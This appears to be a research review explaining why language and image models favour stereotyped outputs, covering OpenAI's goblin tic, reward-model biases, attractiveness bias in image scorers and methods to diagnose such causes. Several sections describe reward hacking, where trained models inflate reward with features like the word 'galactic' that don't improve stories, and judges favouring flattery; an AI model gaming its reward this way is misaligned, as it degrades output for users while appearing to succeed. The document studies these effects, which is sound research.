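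A second investigation traced many of ChatGPT's goblin mentions to "Nerdy", one of several personalities users could choose. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so they were about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in others.

OpenAI argues that if a broad internet trend were the cause, goblins would have appeared more evenly across settings. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Nerdy setting's instructions told the model to use playful language and enjoy the world's strangeness. If people online associate that kind of humour with goblins, a model that only imitated them would also mention goblins mostly in Nerdy responses. OpenAI says the instructions partly explain the habit.

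The evidence from training is better. OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare responses containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with other responses to the same task. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the responses containing these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the words, because those responses were probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward was meant to favour playfulness. A stricter test would replace "goblin" with a duller word in the same sentence and score the response again.

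OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. But as training went on, creature mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the instructions. Pretraining text can't easily explain a rise during reinforcement learning, since the model had already learned from that text. OpenAI's conclusion that the habit spread from the Nerdy training is plausible, but the published evidence doesn't include a training run without the Nerdy reward to rule out another reward as the cause.

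The habit could then pass to later models through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Playful responses, some of which mentioned goblins, earned high rewards, so the model produced more of them. When developers reuse such responses as SFT examples, later models learn the habit directly. OpenAI found many examples with goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's SFT data. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as verbal tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

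Mentions of the creatures fell after OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. This is weak evidence about the reward, because Nerdy had produced two-thirds of the mentions and removing it would have cut the total by about that much anyway. GPT-5.5 is better evidence, because it never offered Nerdy yet mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did without Nerdy. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. OpenAI has since removed the reward, filtered creature words out of its training data and told GPT-5.5 in Codex to avoid goblins.

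This case also shows that comparing training stages can mislead. Someone with only GPT-5.5's checkpoints might find that goblins first became common at SFT and blame the SFT examples, although the habit came from a reward used on an earlier model.

### Where reward models and people disagree

Bharadwaj and colleagues used matched pairs to test five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They made 100 pairs for each feature and collected three human judgments of each pair. They also scored the pairs with four reward models, all trained on the same collection of preference data. The table shows how often the version with more of the feature won, leaving out pairs on which people tied or split.

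| Feature added | Reward models | People |
|---|---|---|
| List formatting | 89.5% | about the same |
| Extra length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |

The human figures for length and jargon have margins of error of 8 to 10 percentage points, so the gaps between people and reward models are too large to be chance. These reward models were close to indifferent to jargon, choosing the version with it slightly less than half the time, whereas people clearly disliked it. For length, reward models and people had opposite preferences. Both favoured lists, so a model that learns to write lists from these scores is learning something that people also prefer.

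The reward models also chose the vaguer answer about 61% of the time, and disagreed with the human majority in more than half of those pairs. For this comparison, though, the human judges were three of the researchers, because the questions needed expert knowledge. The reward models chose flattering answers about as often as people did. Three general-purpose models acting as judges (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro) chose them roughly 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. A developer who replaced a reward model with one of these judges might therefore remove one bias but add a bias towards flattery.

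The preference data partly explains this. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one response contained jargon, raters had chosen it 54.4% of the time. The reward models' 47.5% is much closer to this than to the 20.9% in the matched pairs. A likely reason is that jargon in ordinary responses often comes with expertise. Raters may have chosen the more expert answer despite its jargon, teaching the reward models to treat jargon as a sign of quality.

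If the better-written stories in a preference dataset happened to be set in lighthouses, a reward model might learn to reward the setting even though no rater cared about it.

The training pairs explain the preference for long or vague answers less well. For both features, the correlation with human choices was about the same in the training sample as in the matched pairs, where people mostly rejected the longer version. The reward models might have inherited this preference from the language models they were built on, but the study didn't test that.

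Bharadwaj and colleagues also retrained the reward models on new pairs in which the rejected response had the unwanted feature. The share of pairs won by the jargon version fell by about 26 points, and disagreement with people fell by 17 points. The share won by the longer version fell by 15 points, but agreement with people hardly improved. A modest number of training pairs can therefore change which features a reward model favours, but making its choices match people's is harder.

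This kind of test works only for features that someone has thought to check, and few people would have thought to check for goblins. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a way to find possible biases automatically. Software proposes explanations for a reward model's scores, tests each one by changing the relevant feature, and keeps those that hold up. It found six possible biases in one reward model using 50 pairs of responses.

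### Choosing between two competent texts

Much of what people like in fiction is harder to define than length or jargon. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether automated scorers agree with people about which of two texts is better when neither has obvious mistakes. Twenty language models wrote responses in eight genres, in English and Chinese. Trained annotators scored the responses from 0 to 3, and the researchers kept 1,800 pairs in which at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text.

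Standard reward models, which give each text a single number, agreed with the annotators 52.7% of the time on average, compared with the 50% expected by chance. General-purpose models used as judges agreed 53.9% of the time.

The paper contrasts this with 81.8% for reward models that write out their reasoning first, but that is the best model's result on the English pairs. The three models of this kind averaged about 65% across both languages. The 52.7% may also be slightly wrong, because two of the four standard reward models have almost identical English results in every genre, even though one of them was built for mathematics. This looks like a copying error, and correcting it would probably move the average by only a few points.

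A scorer with an accuracy near 50% can have strong, consistent preferences that match people's about half the time overall, rather than scoring at random. On Chinese promotional writing, for example, OpenAI's o3 agreed with the annotators only 28% of the time, so it usually chose the text they liked less. Training will amplify such preferences as readily as ones that people share.

The annotators were also instructed to give the top score only to original writing, and a 2 to writing that was competent but predictable. A reward model that had accurately learned the tastes of less demanding readers would therefore do badly on this test. The experiments with novice and expert readers suggest that demanding and less demanding readers can have quite different tastes. The 52.7% result shows that standard reward models don't share these annotators' taste, but they may still have learned the tastes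 of other readers.

### Training a story writer on a reward model

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, studied the effects of training a model on such scores for a long time. They trained an already post-trained Qwen model for 200 more steps to write stories, using rewards from a model trained on human preferences between stories.

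The reward rose throughout training, but the stories' score on a separate creative-writing benchmark rose to 58.9 out of 100 and then fell to 54.8. This pattern is called reward hacking, where a model raises its reward through features that don't make its responses better. When the researchers tested the model on 971 prompts that they hadn't used in training, almost all of its stories by the end contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

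The team also tested a remedy in which a second model read a sample of the stories every five steps and described bad habits that seemed to earn high rewards. A third model then checked every new story for those habits, and the story lost half a point for each one. One of the 15 habits listed was dialogue that sounds dramatic but makes no sense. In the example, a character who wants to die is told that he is already dead, and then that his wish for it all to stop is his penance. In other stories, a villain changed sides after one short speech, or the stakes grew absurdly, as when a sheep turned out to be holding a continent together.

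Several of these habits exaggerate things readers enjoy, such as high stakes and a moving ending, which fits the idea that raters like striking text. But the list contains flaws identified by one language model, GLM 5.2, and no people read the stories. GLM 5.2 also proposed the penalties and scored the benchmark, so the penalised version's higher final score (60.5) isn't surprising. For the team's other task, counselling, two other judges confirmed the improvement, but the researchers report no such check for fiction. The count of "galactic" doesn't depend on any judge, so it is the strongest evidence here that training on a reward model can make one theme dominate.

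The source of the space theme is harder to identify. The reward model learned from readers of a Reddit forum, who may well enjoy space stories, but they were choosing between individual stories, not asking for every story to be set in space. Researchers could separate readers' tastes from any bias the reward model added by having people and the model judge matched pairs of stories, one set in space and the other elsewhere.

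Correcting a reward model for known habits can lead to new ones. For counselling, Baldo and colleagues added about 15,000 pairs that marked the known habits as worse, retrained the reward model and restarted training. The model being trained developed mostly different habits, and its benchmark score again rose and then fell. Banning a model's favourite names similarly led to new favourites.

Judges that score stories against written criteria can be exploited too. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), training a small Qwen model with such a judge raised its repetition score from 11.5 to 13.6. Some of its stories also contained stray non-English text, which readers would notice immediately, so human taste is unlikely to explain it. A revised training method lowered the repetition score to 7.5, which suggests that such problems aren't inevitable.

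### Do automated judges like predictable stories?

If post-training makes a model's stories more predictable, it might also teach the model to favour predictable stories when it acts as a judge. Developers who used that judge in training would then make each new model's stories less varied. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested this idea on seven checkpoints from two families of small models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. Each checkpoint wrote about 200 stories and judged 200 pairs of stories written by the other family.

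The stories clearly became more predictable after training. As measured by a base model from the other family, stories by trained OLMo-2 checkpoints were 7% to 9% less surprising per token than those by the OLMo-2 base model, and Zephyr's were about 24% less surprising than its base model's. When the models judged which of two stories was better, their preference for the more predictable one hardly changed with training. For every trained checkpoint, the best estimate of any increase over its base model was less than one percentage point.

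The study used only ten prompts, so the true change could be larger, up to about 2.7 points for a typical pair. Preference training can amplify even a change that small. At β = 0.1, training on a 52.7% preference for predictable stories would nearly triple their odds. The experiment therefore makes a strong learned preference unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a weaker one that could still affect a model's outputs after training.

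A judge might also have favoured predictable text before any post-training. The OLMo-2 base model already favoured it by about 2.5 points for a typical pair, though Zephyr's base model did not. Every pair compared stories from two training stages, so the more predictable story usually came from the later stage and may have differed in other ways.

Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to make cleaner pairs of stories, written by one model and differing only in predictability, but couldn't. Raising the temperature to 1.3 made the stories less predictable and sometimes incoherent. In one story, a map shows a river that hasn't existed for centuries, according to the next line. Asking for an improbable story produced melodrama that was no less predictable than usual. When they read eight pairs without knowing which story was which, they preferred the more predictable story in six of them. This also supports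 the objection that typicality bias may partly be a preference for better writing.

Training did have a large effect when models were asked which of two texts was "more creative". Zephyr's base model chose a real story over the same words in scrambled order 88% of the time, whereas its SFT checkpoint chose the scrambled words 87% of the time. The SFT checkpoint still chose the real story 88% of the time when asked which text was better.

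Other research on finished judges does find a preference for AI writing. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) collected ratings of 100 human and 100 AI stories on 11 qualities. People rated the two groups about equally creative (3.16 out of 5 for the human stories and 3.27 for the AI ones). A model acting as a judge rated the AI stories higher on all 11 qualities, and gave every AI story full marks on six of those qualities. It also tended to give higher scores to text it found more predictable, even for originality and novelty.

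The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Nik Khah and Bahreini measured how training changed a judge's preferences, while Tutone and colleagues measured the preferences of one finished judge, which could have come from pretraining. AI stories are also usually more predictable than human ones, so the judge may have been responding to polish or some other feature AI stories share, rather than to predictability itself. People also rated predictable stories slightly higher, with correlations no stronger than 0.23, so the judge may have exaggerated a human preference.

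Models don't always prefer AI text. In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) asked 13 models which of two passages better matched a given style. One was by the French writer Raymond Queneau, in translation, and the other was by GPT-4. Without labels, the models chose GPT-4's passage 49.4% of the time, and people chose it 55.3% of the time. The models chose GPT-4's passages 34.3 percentage points more often when the labels credited them to a human than when the labels were accurate. For people, the difference was 13.7 points. This comparison is unusually clean because only the label changed. But judging a match in style is a narrower task than judging a story, and some of the models may have recognised Queneau's text.

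### When people disagree or don't mind

People often like several responses to an open-ended request about equally. To see how automated scorers handle such cases, Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 human judgments on 50 prompts. For each prompt, 25 people rated each of 15 responses and compared each of 10 pairs. The researchers then checked how well people's average judgments correlated with scores from six reward models and four automated judges, and with the probabilities from 56 language models.

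The correlations were lower for responses of similar quality and for those on which people disagreed. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the scorers are less well calibrated in these cases, but some of the drop would occur even if the scorers were equally accurate on all responses. If a reward model's score is the average human rating plus an independent error, and the ratings and errors vary by the same amount, the correlation between score and rating is 0.71. Among responses whose ratings vary only half as much, it falls to 0.45, even though the errors are no larger. Where people disagree, the average of 25 ratings is also a less precise measure of what people in general think.

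The errors still matter for training, because if readers like two stories equally, the scorer's error alone decides which gets the higher reward. Errors that vary randomly from story to story won't favour any genre, since they will help some lighthouse stories and hurt others. The scorer creates a stereotype only if it overrates lighthouse stories as a group. Researchers could use these ratings to check whether reward models score the most common idea for each prompt higher than people do.

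## Why do image generators favour one polished look?

Image generators tend to give every subject the same bright, sharp, flattering treatment, which users often call the "AI look". The possible causes are the same as for text but harder to separate, because developers of image models often apply a measure of human taste before training begins.

### Where taste enters

A text-to-image model learns from images paired with captions, mostly from the web. In diffusion, the most common method, software adds random noise to each training image, and the model learns to predict the noise from the noisy image and its caption. To make an image, the model starts with pure noise and removes it in small steps, using the prompt as the caption. Different starting noise gives a different image, so researchers can sample one prompt many times, as they do with text.

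The choice of training images already favours some styles. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) examines the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, a program that scores how good an image looks. Stability AI pretrained the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion on about 1.2 billion images that this program had helped to select. The filter disproportionately kept images whose captions mentioned women and removed those whose captions mentioned men or LGBTQ+ people. Xu (2026) notes in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* that the predictor learned mostly from photographs, and that many of its raters were English-speaking photographers or western AI enthusiasts.

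This kind of filter combines the frequency and rater-preference explanations. Suppose polished pictures make up 10% of the images on the web but are ten times as likely as others to pass the filter. They will make up 53% of the training images, and a model that only imitates its training data will produce them about half the time. The model would be copying a common style, but the style would be common in that data because raters liked it.

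After pretraining, developers may fine-tune the model on a smaller set of images chosen for their looks. They may also use reward models, such as the widely used PickScore, ImageReward and HPS series, which are trained on people's choices between images made from the same prompt. As with stories, voting on individual images can't show whether people would tire of a style, and the reward formula can turn a slight preference into a dominant one.

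Guidance affects variety later, when the model generates an image. At each step, the model makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, and the software combines them:

prediction used = prediction without prompt + scale × (prediction with prompt − prediction without prompt)

At a guidance scale of 1, the model makes its ordinary prediction for the prompt. A higher scale exaggerates whatever distinguishes images that fit the prompt from images in general. Suppose studio portraits and casual snapshots of dogs are equally common, but a portrait is 1.5 times as likely to have the caption "a dog". At a scale of 1, the odds of getting a portrait are 1.5 to 1. At a scale of 5, they would in theory be 1.5⁵ to 1, or about 7.6 to 1, although real sampling follows this rule only roughly. Stronger guidance therefore makes images match the prompt more closely but reduces variety, much as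 a low temperature does for text.

### Do the outputs match the training images?

The best-known test of the frequency hypothesis for images concerns gender, which is easier to count than polish. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, studied 62 occupations. For each occupation, they used four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", and generated 500 images per prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4. They also took 500 training images whose captions named the occupation, and used software to label the people in both sets as male or female by appearance.

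One study measured amplification, which is how much further the outputs were from an even split than the training images were. Women made up 25% of the engineers in the training images and 10% in the outputs, so the distance from 50% grew from 25 to 40 points, an amplification of 15 points. The average amplification over all occupations and prompts depended heavily on which training images the outputs were compared with.

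| Training images used for comparison | Average amplification, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Any caption naming the occupation | 12.57 |
| Captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Captions most similar to the prompt | 6.76 |
| Similar captions without gender words | 4.35 |
| Any caption, with the captions also used as prompts | 0.68 |

The gap shrinks because people who write captions tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. Captions stated the gender of 68% of female mechanics but only 30% of male ones. The prompts didn't mention gender, so the fairest comparison is with images whose captions don't either. Women made up about 10% of the engineers in those images, the same as in the outputs.

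Matching the captions to the prompts therefore removed about two-thirds of the apparent amplification. The remaining amplification was not significantly different from zero for two of the four prompts, but it was still 8.72 points for "A portrait photo of". The 0.68 in the last row understates the model's amplification, because many of those captions specified the gender. For the captions that didn't, it was 2.05 points.

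This is the same problem as counting lighthouses across a whole corpus instead of only in stories that follow a request like the user's.

A newer test covers far more kinds of people. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues used software to label nearly 200 million pictures of people in a public collection of web images. For each of many words, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", they compared the share of women in the collection with the share in 100 images from Stable Diffusion. In a straight-line fit, the share in the collection predicted 64% of the variation in the share in generated images for version 1.1 of the model and 63% for version 1.4.

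This supports the frequency hypothesis but can't rule out amplification, because the line would still fit perfectly if the model doubled every word's distance from an even split. The collection was a stand-in for the model's actual training images, and this may have lowered the figure.

Neither study provides much evidence about lighting or polish, which captions probably mention less often than they mention people. *Moving Alphabet* (2026), a controlled study of video-generating models, tested what happens to features that no training caption mentions. The models still got the direction of movement right, because the captions gave the start and end positions. But nothing in the captions indicated size or colour, so each model drifted towards a default value for these. The default varied unpredictably between models trained from different random starting points.

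A model could therefore settle on one kind of lighting even if nobody preferred it. But random defaults wouldn't explain why many developers' models share the same look, whereas similar filters or reward models could.

### Are newer models less varied?

Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026), in *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, tested variety indirectly. If a generator's pictures of dogs all look alike, software that learns what dogs look like only from those pictures should do badly on real photographs. The researchers used each of 13 open models, released between 2022 and 2025, to make 100,000 images of 200 kinds of object from short prompts naming only the object. They then trained image classifiers on these images.

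Accuracy on real photographs tended to be lower with newer generators, even though they followed prompts better. In a related test, software had to locate the objects. It scored 20.2 when trained on real photographs, 11.9 when trained on images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 (released in 2022), and 3.1 when trained on images from Qwen-Image (2025).

These scores reflect errors in fine texture as well as lack of variety, because the newer models also got textures wrong. Adamkiewicz and colleagues therefore measured coverage, the share of real photographs that have at least one generated image close to them in an embedding. Many of the generators that produced poor training data had low coverage, and their images clustered tightly in a small region of the embedding. Detailed captions raised coverage, so the models could make more varied images than they did by default.

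Strong guidance can't explain these results, because the team set the guidance scale to only 2.0. But newer models differ from older ones in size, training images, captions and fine-tuning, and the team didn't separate the effects of these differences.

*Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (Doh, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) compared faces from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 3.5 Medium. Each model was asked for "attractive" faces, "unattractive" faces and faces with no such description. In the older model, the faces without a description were closer to the unattractive ones. In the newer model, women's faces had moved closer to the attractive ones, while men's faces had not, at least in one of the two embeddings used for the comparison. This study also relies on each model's own version of "attractive", which may differ from people's.

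### Do raters reward attractive faces?

Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, studied one part of the polished look, facial attractiveness, with 47 participants. One group ranked sets of four faces by image quality and the other by aesthetic preference. Participants also rated how attractive each face was. The researchers described all the faces as AI-generated, but two in each set were real photographs.

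To exclude the effect of flaws in the AI images, the researchers compared only the two real photographs in each set. Participants tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher for both quality (p = 0.0018) and aesthetics (p = 0.0006), and the link was stronger for aesthetics (p = 0.028). However, real photographs can also differ in lighting and sharpness, and a better photograph may make the person look more attractive, so part of the link could reflect legitimate judgments of quality.

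The team then used these rankings to simulate a leaderboard. AI images with an average attractiveness rating of 67.9 finished 124 points ahead of real photographs rated 34.1, equivalent to winning about 67% of comparisons. When the real faces were more attractive (63.5 compared with 53.7), they finished only 12 points ahead, but the attractiveness gap was also much smaller. So attractiveness could change a ranking, but the simulation can't show exactly how much it matters compared with whether an image is real.

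Mannering and colleagues tested whether reward models have the same preference by editing 100 faces along 40 features, such as hair colour, nose shape and attractiveness, to make 16,000 images. For four of the five reward models trained on human votes, attractiveness had the strongest correlation with the score, ranging from 0.49 to 0.68. For the fifth, ImageReward, the correlation was only 0.30, possibly because its raters were told to focus more on accuracy and fidelity than on personal taste. Attractiveness was not among the five strongest features for the LAION predictor or for CLIP, a model that matches images to captions. Several of the reward models were built from CLIP, so their preference for attractive faces probably came from the votes.

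The researchers also tested how optimising for a higher score changes the images. They gave PixArt-α the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" and adjusted its starting noise in 20 steps to raise the image's HPSv2.1 score. A separate model's estimate of the faces' attractiveness rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they fine-tuned two generators on reward-model scores, the faces became more attractive, younger and more often female. These experiments are the strongest evidence that the scores can cause the change, because the generator and prompts stayed the same.

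### What happens when the user wants an ugly picture?

A photographer may want blur, and an illustrator may want clashing colours or an angry face. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested whether reward models recognise when an image follows such a request. They had a language model rewrite 300 ordinary captions to ask for usually undesirable qualities, such as poor lighting. Image generators then made one picture from each original caption and one from its rewrite.

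Each scorer received the rewritten prompt with both pictures and had to give the higher score to the picture that followed the prompt better. Another model decided which one did, and its judgments agreed well with people's.

| Scorer | Trained on human preferences? | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP-L | No | 96.5% |
| CLIP-L | No | 91.3% |
| PickScore | Yes | 85.1% |
| ImageReward | Yes | 76.2% |
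| MPS | Yes | 70.6% |
| HPSv2.1 | Yes | 56.5% |
| HPSv3 | Yes | 38.1% |

BLIP and CLIP usually chose correctly, so the prompts weren't too hard to understand. But Guo and colleagues' general claim that reward models penalise unconventional images fits HPSv3 much better than PickScore, which was right 85% of the time. HPSv3 also gave Edvard Munch's painting *The Scream* a score of 5.23, compared with roughly 10 to 15 for typical polished AI images.

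HPSv3 may have done worst because of how its developers chose their data. According to Guo and colleagues, annotators had to agree with professional artists 80% of the time to qualify. The developers then trained only on pairs where confidence in the annotators' agreement was above 95%. This removes careless votes, but it also removes pairs on which people's tastes differ, so the reward model learns mostly from images with broad appeal.

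Guo and colleagues also tested whether such scores change what a generator produces. They compared versions of Flux, a model from Black Forest Labs, on 30 scenes, asking for a different emotion each time. BLIP scored how clearly each face showed that emotion.

| Version of Flux | Angry | Fearful | Sad | Happy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flux Dev | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| DanceFlux, tuned partly on HPSv2.1 scores | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.61 |
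| PrefFlux, tuned to follow complex prompts | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Flux Krea, tuned to one company's taste | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

DanceFlux became better at happy faces and much worse at the others. PrefFlux also had extra training but didn't lose the negative emotions, so the cause seems to be what DanceFlux's reward scored highly rather than extra training in general. There were only 30 scenes, so small differences in the table mean little, but the fall from 0.51 to 0.27 is large. For about 64% of the rewritten prompts, DanceFlux's second picture was no closer to the request than its first.

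Flux Krea shows that training on preferences doesn't have to produce the usual look. Its developers at Krea wanted to avoid the "AI look", so they tuned the model to their own taste instead of a general standard. Guo and colleagues report that the developers think averaging everyone's preferences leads to a compromise that satisfies nobody. Flux Krea followed the unconventional prompts better than the other versions of Flux. But it also started from a rawer version of the model, while Flux Dev had probably been through some aesthetic tuning already, so the comparison can't separate the effect of Krea's taste from that of the starting point.

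### Bias against groups, or against edited photographs?

Xu suspected that some apparent biases in image scorers come from the way researchers test them. If a study compares different pictures of light-skinned and dark-skinned people, the lighting and composition may differ too. Xu instead took 210 real photographs of faces and changed only the skin, making it lighter or darker in small steps.

The LAION predictor and PickScore tended to score the original photograph highest, and lightening or darkening the skin lowered the score. Xu calls this a fidelity preference. To check that it wasn't specific to skin, Xu made the same lightness changes to everything except the skin. The penalty was similar, at 0.81 times the skin penalty for the LAION predictor and 1.22 times for PickScore, with neither ratio significantly different from 1. The other two scorers didn't show this pattern, as ImageReward's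 response was too weak to be sure of and HPSv2's was tiny and in the opposite direction.

The test also showed that generated faces can give misleading results. The LAION predictor seemed to strongly favour darker skin on faces made by another version of Stable Diffusion, but on real photographs it slightly favoured lighter skin.

That is a reason for caution about Mannering and colleagues' edited faces, but it doesn't overturn their result. A scorer that penalised edits in both directions would not give steadily higher scores as a face became more attractive. They also checked HPSv3 on two sets of unedited photographs, where the correlation between score and attractiveness was 0.35, lower than the 0.52 for edited faces but still clearly positive.

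Xu's result doesn't rule out bias between groups either. A scorer could give any photograph a lower score after it is edited and still score photographs of some groups higher than those of others. Xu also acknowledges that the test changed only the lightness of people's skin, not their hair or facial features. Xu describes a larger audit by Abdel Magid and colleagues, who adjusted images to get higher scores from ImageReward and HPS. Afterwards, a classifier labelled more than 80% of the Black subjects as White.

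A preference for sharp images might contribute to the polished look. Blurring lowered the LAION predictor's scores about six times as much as changes in skin lightness did, so filtering images with it would probably favour sharp pictures. But PickScore gave strongly blurred photographs higher scores than the originals, so not all scorers favour sharpness.

### The typical picture or the correct one?

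Scorers can also favour the most typical example of a category. Roy, Bhatia and Eger (2026) built 45,400 pairs of images to test this in *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics*. In one pair, the prompt describes an animal beside a pond with a single small branch behind it. The correct picture shows a cockroach and one branch, while the incorrect picture shows a cat, a more typical animal, but gets the branch wrong. Other pairs contrast ordinary and unusual objects, or people who fit or don't fit a social stereotype.

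In a sample of 900 pairs, most human judges chose the correct picture in 82% to 91% of cases, depending on the category. PickScore chose it in only 31% to 34%, ImageReward in 48% to 62%, and GPT-5, used as a judge, in 51% to 56%.

The figures near 50% could mean that the branch didn't affect the scores. Figures well below 50% are better evidence of a bias towards typical pictures, because a scorer that ignored the branch and didn't favour either animal would be right about half the time. A cleaner test would add pairs in which both pictures show a cat and only the branch differs. The researchers asked the human judges only which picture matched the prompt, and the judges might well have preferred the cat if asked which picture they liked.

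CLIPScore, which uses CLIP to measure how well an image matches its prompt, was correct in only 25% to 32% of pairs. CLIP had done well on Guo and colleagues' prompts, probably because those described qualities of the whole picture rather than one small detail. CLIP learned from images and captions rather than votes, so raters' taste can't explain its preference for typical animals. A likelier reason is that web captions use the word "animal" for cats far more often than for cockroaches. If so, a reward model built on CLIP could favour typical subjects because they are common in CLIP's training data, and attractive faces because people voted for them.

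## How can the explanations be told apart in a new case?

Suppose a new model answers "write a story" with a ghost story 60% of the time. (The model and all its figures below are invented.) Researchers should first write down what counts as a ghost story and confirm the 60% with about 1,000 samples, spread over several wordings of the request. They can then look for the cause by sampling earlier versions of the model, searching its training data, and having people and reward models score matched stories. Retraining the model gives the best evidence of the cause but costs the most, so it makes sense to leave it until last.

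### Sampling each checkpoint

Researchers would send "write a story" to every checkpoint under the same settings and count the ghost stories among the coherent responses. They would also need to try other openings that lead to a story on the base model, such as the heading of a fiction page or the start of an assistant's reply.

Suppose ghost stories make up 4% of the base model's stories, 35% after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), 55% after preference training and 60% after the last round of reinforcement learning. SFT accounts for just over half of the rise in percentage points. But a reward multiplies the odds of a response, so odds are a better scale for comparing stages. The odds of a ghost story rise 13-fold in SFT, 2.3-fold in preference training and 1.2-fold in the last round. On a logarithmic scale, SFT accounts for about 71% of the rise in odds.

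*The Alignment Tax* (2026) compared ten answers to each of 200 questions from the base and instruction-tuned versions of one Qwen model. When grouped by shared word pairs, the base model's answers fell into 9.26 groups on average and the tuned model's into 3.58. The paper attributes the drop to alignment, but comparing only these two versions doesn't show how much each training stage contributed.

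Extra controls make the checkpoint test stronger. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee asked models to pick options at random with stated probabilities and measured the error from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (no overlap). OLMo 2's error rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after SFT, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. Further training does not in itself increase the error. When a Qwen base model was trained on trillions of extra tokens without instructions, its error fell from 0.20 to 0.17, while the instruction-tuned version had an error of 0.54.

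Jang and colleagues also kept the prompt fixed and added increasing fractions of the weight difference between OLMo 2's base and SFT models to the base model. The error grew with the size of the change and reached 0.41 when they went 25% past the SFT model. Doing the same with the ghost-story model would show whether the change in weights or the change in prompt format produces the ghosts.

Another option is to undo post-training in part of the network. Zhang, Wang and Soh (*Not All Layers Need Tuning*, 2026) put the base model's weights back into a block of middle or later layers in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. To choose the block, they asked for random digits and letters and picked the one that gave the most variety while keeping at least 90% of the tuned model's ability to give valid answers. The resulting models also wrote more varied stories, poems and jokes while keeping most of the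 tuned models' quality. This is good evidence that changes made in post-training suppress variety, although it doesn't show whether SFT or preference training made them.

### Counting ghost stories in the training data

The next step is to measure how often ghost stories follow similar requests in the training text. Researchers should decide which contexts count as similar before seeing any results, or they could keep changing the definition until the numbers match. They also need to check the genre labels by hand, because when a genre is rare, a classifier with even a modest error rate can produce more false matches than true ones.

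The researchers should count ghost stories separately in the pretraining text and the post-training data. Suppose ghost stories make up 5% of the stories that follow a request in the pretraining text and 30% of the SFT answers to bare requests. The first figure would explain the base model's 4%, and the second would explain most of the rise to 35%. The researchers would then need to find out who wrote the SFT answers and, if another model did, ask the same questions about that model. In the preference data, they should count ghost stories among the rejected responses as well as the preferred ones.

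### Scoring matched stories

A matched-pair test can show whether people or the developer's reward model favour ghosts. For example, the noises in the attic could come from a ghost in one version of a story and from a lodger nobody knew about in the other.

The main difficulty is that even a very small preference among raters could cause the rise. At β = 0.1, a reward gap of only 0.08 is enough for preference training to raise the ghost share from 35% to 55%. That gap corresponds to raters choosing the ghost version 52% of the time. An experiment would need about 4,700 independent judgments to have an 80% chance of detecting such a preference. A study with 500 judgments would probably miss it, so finding no preference would be weak evidence that raters had not caused the rise.

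The reward model is easier to test because it can score thousands of pairs with little compute. If it scores ghost versions about 0.08 higher on average, that could explain the rise during preference training. If it scores them no higher, the rise probably has another cause.

### Retraining without the suspect

If the researchers suspect the SFT examples, they could reduce ghost stories from 30% to 4% of the answers to bare requests, replace the removed ones with stories of similar quality in other genres, and repeat every later training stage. Removing all the ghost stories would be a worse test, because it might teach the model to avoid them. A control run should replace the same number of stories without changing the mix of genres. The researchers should also train each version with several random seeds, because one genre could dominate the outputs of a single run by chance.

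If the later stages multiply the odds as before, the final share should fall to about 10%. If the researchers instead leave the examples alone and remove the reward's preference for ghosts, it should fall to about 40%. With both changes, it should fall to about 5%. The effect of each cause depends on whether the others are present, so no single percentage can be "the part due to SFT".

They should also check what replaces the ghost stories. If the other genres all become more common, the examples were probably the main cause. If 60% of the stories are now about clockmakers, the training narrows the model to one genre whatever the examples contain, and the examples only affect which one.

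| Explanation | Base model | Where the share rises | Similar contexts in training data | Matched pairs | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common in pretraining text | About 60% ghosts | Nowhere | About 60% in pretraining text | No preference | Falls only if the pretraining text changes |
| Common in SFT examples | Few ghosts | SFT | About 60% in SFT answers | No preference | Falls with fewer ghosts in the examples |
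| Human raters prefer ghosts | Few ghosts | Preference training | Few ghosts in pretraining or SFT data | People and reward model favour ghosts | Falls if the reward ignores genre |
| Reward model has its own bias | Few ghosts | Training on its scores | Few ghosts in pretraining or SFT data | Only the reward model favours ghosts | Falls if the reward is corrected |
| Narrowing onto any genre | Ghosts are one genre of many | Wherever variety falls on all prompts | Few ghosts | No preference | Another genre takes over |
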